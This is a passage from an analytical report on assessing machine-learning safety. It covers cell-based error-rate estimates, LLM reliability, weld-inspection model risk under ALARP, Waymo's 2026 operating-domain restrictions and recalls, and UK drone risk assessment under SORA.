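The weakest figure here is the tolerable rate of collisions. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but acknowledge that there may be too little data on how well those people perform. They also list ALARP among the principles that could set the target. ALARP cannot produce a target by itself, because its requirements depend on the cost of the next safeguard.

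### Adding up the cells

To estimate the classifier's actual error rate, Dong and colleagues extend a method that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, had introduced. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and combine the results for each cell:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong, and m is the number of cells. Opᵢ is the share of inputs in service that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of an error on an input from that cell. Engineers call the set of shares the operational profile.

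With three very large cells, the sum for the underwater robot might look like this:

| Cell | Share of use | Chance of error in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% |
| Murky water | 9% | 1 in 500 | 0.018% |
| Silt stirred up by the robot | 1% | 1 in 20 | 0.050% |
| All conditions | 100% | | 0.077%, or about 1 in 1,300 |

The detector's error rate is above the target of one in 2,000, and almost two-thirds of its errors occur in the 1% of its use when the robot has stirred up silt. Eliminating errors in clear water would reduce the total by only 12%. If the operator kept the robot far enough from the seabed to avoid stirring up silt, the error rate would fall to about one in 3,700, which would meet the target without any change to the software.

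Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that. They use the density of the collected data to estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell during use, and run the classifier on random inputs from the cell to estimate its error rate there.

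This works for simple data. In a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, the inputs were points on a square, which the researchers divided into 62,500 cells. But an image from the underwater robot contains 196,608 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in two would give far more cells than anyone could test. So for images, the researchers compress each example to a handful of numbers (eight for the robot) and use those to estimate how common such images are. They then test noisy versions of a sample of images.

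### How the estimates compare with ordinary tests

The table shows Dong and colleagues' results on public test data. In adversarial training, developers train the model on images altered to fool it.

| Data and training | Errors on an ordinary test set | Estimated chance of error from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
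| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

These differences are a problem for the method. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent actual use. If so, the error rate on an ordinary test set is already a fair estimate of λ, and the two columns should roughly agree. The model made 235 errors on the 10,000 test digits, which puts the true rate between about 2.1% and 2.7% with 95% confidence. The cell estimate is 50 times lower than the test result and ten times lower than the model's error rate on the digits it was trained on.

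Some of the method's assumptions could explain the gaps. Many cells on the square contain no labelled example, and for those the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct. A classifier that was wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. For images, the method tests versions rebuilt from the compressed data, which are cleaner than the originals and may be easier to classify. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. In practice that means adding random noise to every pixel, which may be why the estimate for the normally trained photograph classifier is so high.

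The stated confidence does not cover these assumptions. For the points on a square, the method gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. This bound is barely above the method's central estimate and far below the 1.80% from the ordinary test.

The robot studies were mainly demonstrations. In simulation, adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate, but the detector's mean average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On a wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable. They also tried the method on CORONET, a hospital tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. CORONET uses only 11 inputs, and the estimate matched the result of 100,000 random samples.

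Dong and colleagues list the operational profile, the correct labels and the spread of inputs within a cell among the inherent difficulties of assessing machine learning, and they find it hard to justify treating the cells as independent. Their estimate covers only classification, so it leaves out whether the detector locates an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it. They still doubt that any method with weaker assumptions is as rigorous. But a large labelled test set drawn from real use needs fewer assumptions and seems the better choice for estimating a single overall error rate. The cells are more useful for working out what happens when use changes.

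### When use, labels or the model change

Suppose the underwater robot moves to a site where silt clouds 5% of its images, up from 1%, and the clear-water share falls by the same four percentage points. Its overall error rate rises from one in 1,300 to about one in 360 with no change to the software. To calculate this before the first mission, an operator needs separate figures for each cell, not just the overall rate.

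*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses larger cells that engineers can name, such as rain at night. It tests a detector on 10,000 road images and counts how many of the people in the images the detector finds.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
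| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure barely reflects the failure in fog because few of the images were foggy. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case where performance looks adequate but the evidence is thin. That assessment is too favourable. If the 22 sightings were independent, the true share is between about 8% and 45% with 95% confidence, so the detector is clearly worse there than in daylight. This is enough evidence for a developer to justify keeping the car out of such fog, but not enough to estimate the detector's failure rate there precisely.

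Ten conditions with four possible values each make about a million cells, most of which would have few or no labels. The tests included one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS still gives a 33% chance of detecting the next one, which comes entirely from its starting assumption. CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight and cannot account for conditions that nobody listed.

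Updating a model means estimating new error rates for every cell, although the shares of use still hold. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares retraining policies on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. It finds that retraining only when monitoring shows a need can keep performance steadier than retraining on a schedule, at much lower cost. The saving could be larger for a safety component, because each retraining also means repeating the tests.

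Xingyu Zhao, who worked on the cell method, has since applied the same reasoning to language models. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a language model has no single failure rate, because people ask it for different things. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and it scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. GPT-4o would therefore fail about 13% of the time for someone whose questions were nine-tenths the easier kind, and about 41% of the time if nine-tenths were the harder kind.

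Their method assumes that each task is independent and starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to AI agents that use memory and tools to carry out long tasks. Zhao thinks agents need a different unit of assessment, perhaps a whole mission, because an early action changes the conditions for later ones.

Zhao also addresses variation within a cell, which Dong and colleagues assumed to be even. Two prompts can mean the same thing and get different answers. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Assessors therefore need to know which wordings people use. If they don't know, Zhao suggests assuming the least favourable of several plausible patterns of use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) develops this approach.

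Judging the answers adds another source of error. Human raters disagree, and a language model used as a judge may favour long answers or its own. Zhao wants assessors to include this uncertainty in the result and to accept a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough. In Zhao's example of a customer-support system, the limit is 2.5%, so an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9% would not pass.

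AMLAS recommends deliberately including many hard cases in test sets. Assessors need to correct the results from such a set before using them to estimate a failure rate. They can reweight the results to match real use, but only if they know how often each kind of case occurs. Zhao adds that even a low average failure rate does not establish safety, because safety depends on how much harm the failures do.

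### The cost of a wrong answer about a weld

Di Francesco and colleagues put harm into the calculation directly. They define model risk as the expected impact of using a model, counting useful outputs as negative costs. For a finite number of situations s and outputs o, it is

R = Σ P(s) × P(o given s) × I(s, o)

where I is the impact of acting on output o when the true situation is s. A firm calculates R for each way of doing the job, including its existing one, and chooses the lowest.

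Di Francesco and colleagues use the example of a construction project that checks welds by X-ray. An inspector charges £350 an image. A neural network is much quicker, but it may pass a bad weld, which could then leak or rupture. They model the cost of failure as a distribution with a mean of about £97,500. They apply the full cost to a missed lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach through the joint), half to a missed crack and a tenth to missed porosity (gas bubbles).

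They compare an inspector, the network alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the welds that the network reports as cracked or lacking penetration. After 246 test images, the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures, was:

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
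| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The best choice depends on how many welds are bad. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. On a job with 1,000 welds, it saves about £109,000 compared with the inspector if 90% are sound, but costs about £88,000 more if only 80% are. A less careful welding crew could therefore reverse the decision. The firm can recalculate for a different share of bad welds without retesting the network, but a change in the steel or the X-ray equipment could alter the network's error rates and would require new tests.

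The result for lack of penetration depends on very little evidence. The network caught all 60 welds with this defect in the test. Taken at face value, that would make it cheaper than the inspector, at £3,000 a weld. The network comes out more expensive because the statistical method starts by adding one imaginary result of each kind. This gives the network an estimated 1 in 64 chance of passing a bad weld, which adds about £1,500 to its cost per weld.

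Some caution is reasonable, since 60 successes cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%. On these costs, the network is better than the inspector only if it misses fewer than about one in 270 such welds. Showing that at 95% confidence would require about 800 images of such welds without a miss.

The example also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic. They chose this assumption to give the network the hardest comparison, but it leaves out the risk of existing practice, which their method is supposed to include. An inspector who missed more than about 4% of cracks would cost more on cracked welds than the network does.

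### Why breaking even is not enough

Di Francesco and colleagues then ask how much more testing is worth paying for. Better knowledge of the network's error rates has value only if it might lead the firm to choose a different method. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, they put the value of perfect knowledge at £5,107. They treat model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

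That is an ordinary cost-benefit test, which is weaker than the legal test of gross disproportion. If the whole £5,107 represented harm to people, a disproportion factor of three would raise the limit on testing costs to about £15,300.

ALARP and an expected-value test can require different methods. On the job with 1,000 welds, 90% of them sound, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost, but it leaves about £180,000 of expected failures that the perfect inspector would prevent. Using the inspector for every weld would cost about £290,000 more in inspection and repairs, which is too much under an expected-value test. With a disproportion factor of three, ALARP would require the firm to spend up to £540,000 to prevent those failures, so it would have to use the inspector.

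Some of the £180,000 would be damage to the firm's own property. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations, a firm subtracts avoided property damage from the cost of the measure, so the factor does not multiply it. The inspector would still be required if about a third of the total were harm to people. Di Francesco and colleagues combine all the losses in one figure, so a firm using their method for an ALARP decision would first have to separate them.

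Inspectors from HSE or ONR would also ask what more the firm could do, and choosing the cheapest of three methods does not answer that. In the hybrid method, the weld inspector checks only the welds that the network has flagged. This avoids needless repairs but does not catch the bad welds that the network passes, which cause all the failures in the calculation. A firm trying to reduce the risk would consider having the weld inspector check the passed welds about which the network was least certain.

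## Automated road vehicles and limits on where they may drive

Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads decide which places, speeds and weather a vehicle can handle, and restrict it to those conditions. The same safeguard can lower an underwater robot's error rate without any change to its software, for example by keeping it out of silt. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to tighten its limits several times in 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. Its published record at the time showed far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

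### How a restricted domain reduces risk

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include place, weather, speed and road type. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call limiting the ODD the most common approach in current roll-outs of highly automated driving. Developers cannot test every possible traffic situation because the number is practically infinite.

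To use the operational design domain (ODD) as a safeguard, a developer describes the domain and excludes any conditions for which it has little evidence. The vehicle or its operator must notice when the vehicle is leaving the domain and bring it to a safe state, usually by stopping out of the way. As evidence accumulates, the developer widens the domain in stages.

Limiting the conditions in which vehicles may drive suits a system with an unknown failure rate. Suppose a driverless shuttle service covers a million miles a year, 20,000 of them in fog, and nobody knows how often its vehicles would kill someone in fog. Suspending the service in fog removes that risk whether the rate is one death in 100,000 miles or one in 100 million.

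The rate matters only for deciding whether the suspension is worth its cost. Suppose the suspension costs the operator £40,000 a year. At £1m per death prevented and a disproportion factor of ten, the operator must stay out of fog unless it can show that its vehicles would kill fewer than one person per five million miles in fog. Under the zero-failure bound, that would take about 15 million miles in fog without a death, or 750 years of service. To justify driving in fog, the operator will therefore have to rely on simulation and on events less serious than deaths.

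A small domain also makes tests more representative. A shuttle that makes 5,200 trips a year along a route with 20 junctions passes each junction 5,200 times. A year without mistakes is evidence, at 95% confidence, that it makes less than one mistake in about 1,700 passes at each junction. If the same amount of driving were spread over a city with 5,000 junctions, the shuttle would pass each one about 21 times, and a year without mistakes would be evidence only that it makes less than one mistake in seven passes.

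Limits on where a vehicle may drive help only if the vehicle can detect that it has left its domain. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety practice often relied on people to stay within limits, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. They argue that a driverless vehicle must by default enforce its own limits. It may have to prevent a journey from starting, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change too quickly for it to avoid them. Someone also has to tell the operator what the limits are, which nobody did for the Army crews who landed Watchkeeper in cloud.

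If the shuttle relies on its own camera to judge the fog and the camera fails to detect it, the shuttle will keep driving when it is most likely to miss a pedestrian. A separate visibility sensor or a weather service would be a better basis for the limit. But Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely, so even then it may be unclear after a crash whether the vehicle failed inside its ODD or had already left it. A developer that reports only failures inside the ODD has a reason to say the vehicle had left it.

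Stopping is not always safe. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen note that some vehicles obstruct emergency crews by stopping to avoid a crash. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and left robotaxis stranded on a different street. In the worst example they give, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then pulled over with the person underneath.

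### Approval for a particular route

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) sets out how a regulator could use restrictions of this kind, mainly for low-speed vehicles such as shuttles. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA wrote it with the University of York and two other partners for the Department for Transport. The report distinguishes the ODD, which describes what the designers intended, from the target operating domain, which describes where the vehicle will actually work. The target domain must name the real route or area. "Urban roads with a 30 mph limit" could be part of an ODD but not a target domain, because it could describe thousands of places.

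A third term, the current operating domain, refers to the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. For example, a shuttle designed for light rain might encounter a flood on its target route in Milton Keynes. The regulator can compare the ODD with the target domain before service begins, but only the vehicle or its operator can compare either with the current domain.

Under the proposed scheme, the manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submits another for the deployment. A significant share of the full-system tests must take place on the actual route. HORIBA MIRA would not let a company test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for Milton Keynes. It considers "go-anywhere" approvals impracticable for the foreseeable future.

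The manufacturer also lists which equipment must be working in each operating mode. If one sensor fails, the shuttle might continue at 10 mph in daylight but not at night. The vehicle must stay safe if it loses satellite positioning or contact with its control room. This requirement would address strandings like the one caused by the concert only if stopping in the road counted as unsafe.

Testers should record near misses as well as collisions, because a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian has a dangerous fault even if the pedestrian stays on the pavement. Recording near misses also reveals such faults with less testing. If only one undetected pedestrian in 500 steps into the shuttle's path, testers who count only collisions will have to wait, on average, for 500 detection failures before they notice the fault.

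The main drawback of approving each route separately is repeated work. Waymo's results suggest that some of that work may be unnecessary for a mature system. Its cars' rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five cities, while the human rate for comparable driving ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. But Waymo chose and mapped those areas before driving in them, so the figures do not show how its cars would perform in a city it had not prepared for.

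### Waymo's restrictions in 2026

Waymo widened its ODD in stages. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD on 21 November 2025, adding areas that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo had also begun offering freeway rides to the public that month. The freeway service led to most of the restrictions below. The entries for April and May come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooding, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction, both published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

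| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 20 April | Detected flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on slowly | Waymo excluded places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco (seven cars) | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to return on 25 June |
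| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes in at least eight incidents | Waymo changed its software on 6 November |
| November, a few days later | Entered closed freeway lanes again (three cars) | Waymo recalled the system on 19 November |

The last two rows come from Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. By the time of the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It did so on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the decision followed two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, but nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to 5 November. In the other,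 a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. It had offered freeway rides in five areas and kept driving on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It can keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, so it can collect evidence while that person provides the missing safeguard.

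The flood is a case where the method worked well. Waymo's car had recognised the water but responded badly, and correcting that response would take time. On the same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from similar roads. It could do this without knowing how often a car would drive into a flood or waiting for new software.

Construction zones are harder to exclude because their locations have to be known. Waymo can mark planned works on a map, but its cars have to recognise cones that a road crew has just put down, and failing to recognise construction zones was part of the defect. A rule to avoid construction would therefore depend on the ability the cars lacked. They can reliably tell whether they are on a freeway, so they can follow a rule that excludes all freeways, but Waymo then loses every freeway journey to avoid a few dangerous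 ones.

The return in June also relied heavily on the software correction. Waymo went back to Phoenix first, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* listed Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area as the next places. Opening one city at a time limits exposure, but it gives useful evidence only if the cars meet enough closures in the first city. For example, 300 closures without a wrong entry would support a claim of less than one wrong entry per 100 closures. If the whole fleet then met 1,000 closures a month, up to ten wrong entries a month would be consistent with that evidence.

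The recalls of 19 November covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they affected 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Excluding freeways does not address the problem with hand signals, because police can direct traffic at any intersection. That problem needs better software or help from a remote worker.

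Waymo's earlier software fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses may also have failed. The company said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining the fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents occurred after it was deployed. Keeping cars off school-bus routes at the beginning and end of the school day would be a cruder remedy, but Waymo could enforce it using a map and the time of day.

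### What 271 million miles can establish

Waymo publishes its crash record and compares it with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
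| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference across so many crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police.

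The evidence about deaths is much weaker. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a human baseline of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, a little above recent American rates. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3.9 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The table treats each fatal crash as one death and shows what Waymo could claim after zero, one or two fatal crashes.

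| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit on the rate per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 26% |

With no fatal crashes, Waymo would only just be able to claim to be safer than the baseline, and a single one would rule out that claim. There has been at least one. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, records that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and a man died. Waymo was not to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Leaving this crash out would be fair only if the human figures also left out every crash in which a driver was hit while waiting at a light.

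The calculation is rough. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, and a fatal crash often involves several, so a human benchmark on the same basis could be higher than 1.42. A benchmark for city streets might be lower. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

Showing that a fleet's death rate is half the human baseline would require about 420 million miles without a death. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* adds a safety factor of two, which raises the requirement to 844 million miles. To show that deaths had fallen by 82%, as injury crashes have, Waymo would need about 1.2 billion miles without a death. A fleet that was exactly that safe would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

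It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths with automated cars. Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, and alcohol and fatigue do not affect its cars. But this expectation is inferred from other kinds of crash, and would be wrong if automated cars had rare failures that were usually fatal.

The comparison is also narrower than the question California faced in November. Its human benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The 82% reduction is therefore almost no evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are near freeway construction, where workers may be on foot and traffic is fast.

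Waymo also pools the miles driven by every version of its software, although strictly each change would restart the count of failure-free miles. Waymo justifies this by saying that researchers commonly group versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the miles would leave too few in each group. This is a fair defence of an estimate of past benefit, but it does not show that the next version is as safe as the average of the earlier ones, so Waymo relies on a separate safety case to decide whether to release it.

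The figures can also omit harm to other people. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV on a freeway that tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If nothing touched the Waymo, the comparison would exclude that crash even if the Waymo's driving had contributed to it.

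### Four tests of acceptable safety

Engineers and regulators disagree about what a driverless vehicle has to achieve. There are four main tests:

| Test | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| ALARP | No further safeguard is available at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate |
| Positive risk balance | The vehicle causes less harm overall than human drivers |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk is one that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances |
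| Careful and competent driver | The vehicle is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver |

Suppose a fleet is expected to kill two people over its life, on journeys where average drivers would kill ten and careful and competent drivers would kill four, so it passes both comparisons. If an extra sensor costing £1m would prevent half a death, the fleet's risk is not ALARP without it, because a disproportion factor of ten requires the operator to spend up to £5m on that reduction. If both expected deaths would result from the cars failing to give way to fire engines, a regulator could find that risk unreasonable however low the total was.

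Waymo's overall safety record was much better than that of human drivers, but NHTSA looks for specific defects and patterns of behaviour, and has not historically considered a vehicle's overall balance of risk. A car that drives into closed lanes can therefore need a recall even if it prevents many more injuries elsewhere. This seems right, because a good overall record doesn't justify leaving a correctable danger in place.

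The main car industry standards are based on the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a computer crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its design or sensors are not good enough, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. Under ISO 21448, developers search for unknown hazardous situations and reduce them until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

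Under ALARP, a developer whose vehicle already poses no unreasonable risk would still have to make any cheap improvement that was available. Conversely, a developer could have done everything practicable about low sun and still have an unreasonable risk. The developer can resolve this by limiting the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude roads that face the sun at particular times. Koopman and Widen add that industry practice tends to judge each hazard separately, whereas the newer American standard UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle.

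HORIBA MIRA would let manufacturers base their safety arguments on ALARP, positive risk balance, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as an existing one, or a comparison with an average or a "competent and careful" driver. It rejects a universal numerical limit. That flexibility is useful while methods are developing, but a manufacturer is likely to choose whichever test its vehicle passes most easily.

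Britain has since written one of these comparisons into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. Assessors judge a vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to travel, so the ODD is part of the legal test.

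The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it opened a call for evidence on the safety principles and announced that small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026. Its target for the full scheme was the second half of 2027. Until ministers settle the principles, developers know the standard in outline but not what evidence will satisfy it.

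A careful and competent driver is a stricter comparison than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also much harder to measure. Waymo uses a similar idea, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but explains that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Developers can instead simulate how an attentive driver would respond in particular situations. In a study of this kind, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results depend on choosing the right situations, and past human crashes would include few of the mistakes that only a computer makes.

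### ALARP for an immature technology

Koopman and Widen argue that lowering total risk is not enough for acceptable safety, and that developers should also consider who bears the risk, whether the vehicle obeys the law and whether it obstructs emergency services. For example, 11 of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. ALARP does not depend on a comparison with human drivers, but for a new technology it can be both too lax and too strict.

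ALARP can be too lax because it requires only what is practicable, and the makers of a new system may not know how to correct its worst faults at a reasonable cost. The amount an operator must be prepared to spend also depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault is expected to cause 0.01 deaths in a trial of ten cars. With a disproportion factor of ten, the operator need spend no more than £100,000 on correcting it. In a fleet of 4,000 cars driven in the same way, the fault would be expected to cause four deaths, and the limit would be £40m. An operator could therefore comply with ALARP without correcting the fault during the trial, when correcting it would be easiest.

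ALARP can be too strict because it considers the new system's own risk but not the risk it replaces. If a robotaxi causes a fifth as many injuries as the drivers it replaces, each month's delay to fit another sensor keeps people in more dangerous cars. Sensors and software also improve quickly, so there may always be another safeguard that has just become affordable. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer vehicles early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

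The best reply is that ALARP was meant to be used with HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk, which still applies when no correction is practicable. An operator can also nearly always restrict the ODD. Waymo could not promptly get its cars to recognise every closed lane, but it could stop using freeways. To justify refusing, it would have had to show that the value of the lost journeys grossly outweighed the risk, which is much harder than showing that the software was difficult to correct.

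The objection about strictness can also be answered, because delay is part of the sacrifice that an operator weighs against a safeguard. If fitting a sensor would keep safer cars off the road for a year, the extra injuries count against fitting it. The operator should compare whole plans, including one in which the cars start now on familiar streets and get the sensor before driving on harder ones.

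This part of the reply works only where there is good evidence that the vehicle is safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo has that evidence for injuries on city streets, so it has a reasonable argument against delay there, but it has no comparable evidence for freeways. Its passengers may also come from buses and trains rather than private cars. Koopman and Widen point out that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than public transport, so a robotaxi that was only as safe as those cars would increase deaths if it replaced trips by public transport.

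## Civil drones and limits on who is exposed

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) restricts drones mainly by how many people a crash could hit, whereas Waymo restricts its cars to conditions they can handle. The CAA can therefore accept an aircraft of uncertain reliability if few people are underneath. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the usual method for flights too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to need a fully certified aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it.

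JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets fixed targets for harm to people not involved in the flight. On the ground, the target is less than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is less than one collision per ten million hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by sight, and less than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The CAA adopted a British version, UK SORA, on 3 March 2025 (CAA, 2025), and it took effect on 23 April (Mortimer, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, 2025).

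### The ground-risk calculation

The expected number of deaths on the ground is roughly

deaths per hour = crashes per hour × people per square metre × lethal area in square metres

Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours and kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. If 100 people live on each square kilometre below, there is one person per 10,000 square metres, so a crash has a one in 1,000 chance of killing somebody. That gives one death per million hours, which is the limit. In the table, only the population density varies, and the last column applies the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence.

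| People per square km | Typical place | Deaths per million hours at one crash in 1,000 hours | Crash rate that would meet the target | Crash-free hours to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Open country with footpaths | 0.05 | 1 in 50 hours | 150 |
| 100 | Scattered settlements | 1 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 500 | Villages | 5 | 1 in 5,000 hours | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | Towns | 50 | 1 in 50,000 hours | 150,000 |
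| 50,000 | Cities | 500 | 1 in 500,000 hours | 1.5 million |

Over a town, the drone exceeds the target by a factor of 50. The operator could route it around the town, or make it 50 times more reliable and prove this with 150,000 hours of flight, which would take one drone 17 years of continuous flying.

### From a route to an assurance level

The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* replaces this sum with bands. Suppose a company wants to carry blood samples between two clinics with a winged drone that is 3 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres a second. The busiest part of the route has 500 people per square kilometre.

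The company first looks up a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the highest population density below it. This drone is in class 5. It would be in class 6 if the population density were ten times higher, or if the drone were 8 metres across, which would raise the assumed lethal area from 65 to 650 square metres.

The company can then claim credit for mitigations. It can lower the class by one if the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house, since people indoors would be safe. Under the CAA's *M2*, which covers parachutes and similar devices, it can lower the class by one more for cutting the risk to people by about 90%, or by two more for 99% if the device works automatically. With the roof credit and a parachute that cuts the risk by 90%, the drone is in class 3.

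Air risk comes next and has four classes, from a to d. Uncontrolled airspace starts in class c because a light aircraft may be there without anyone knowing. Airspace that airliners use for instrument approaches is in class d. Flying within 100 feet of a building can lower the risk to class a because few pilots would go there. The classes rely mainly on airspace rules because the CAA considers encounter rates hard to predict in a general model. The CAA's *Annex C* explains that an operator can also limit when and where it flies.

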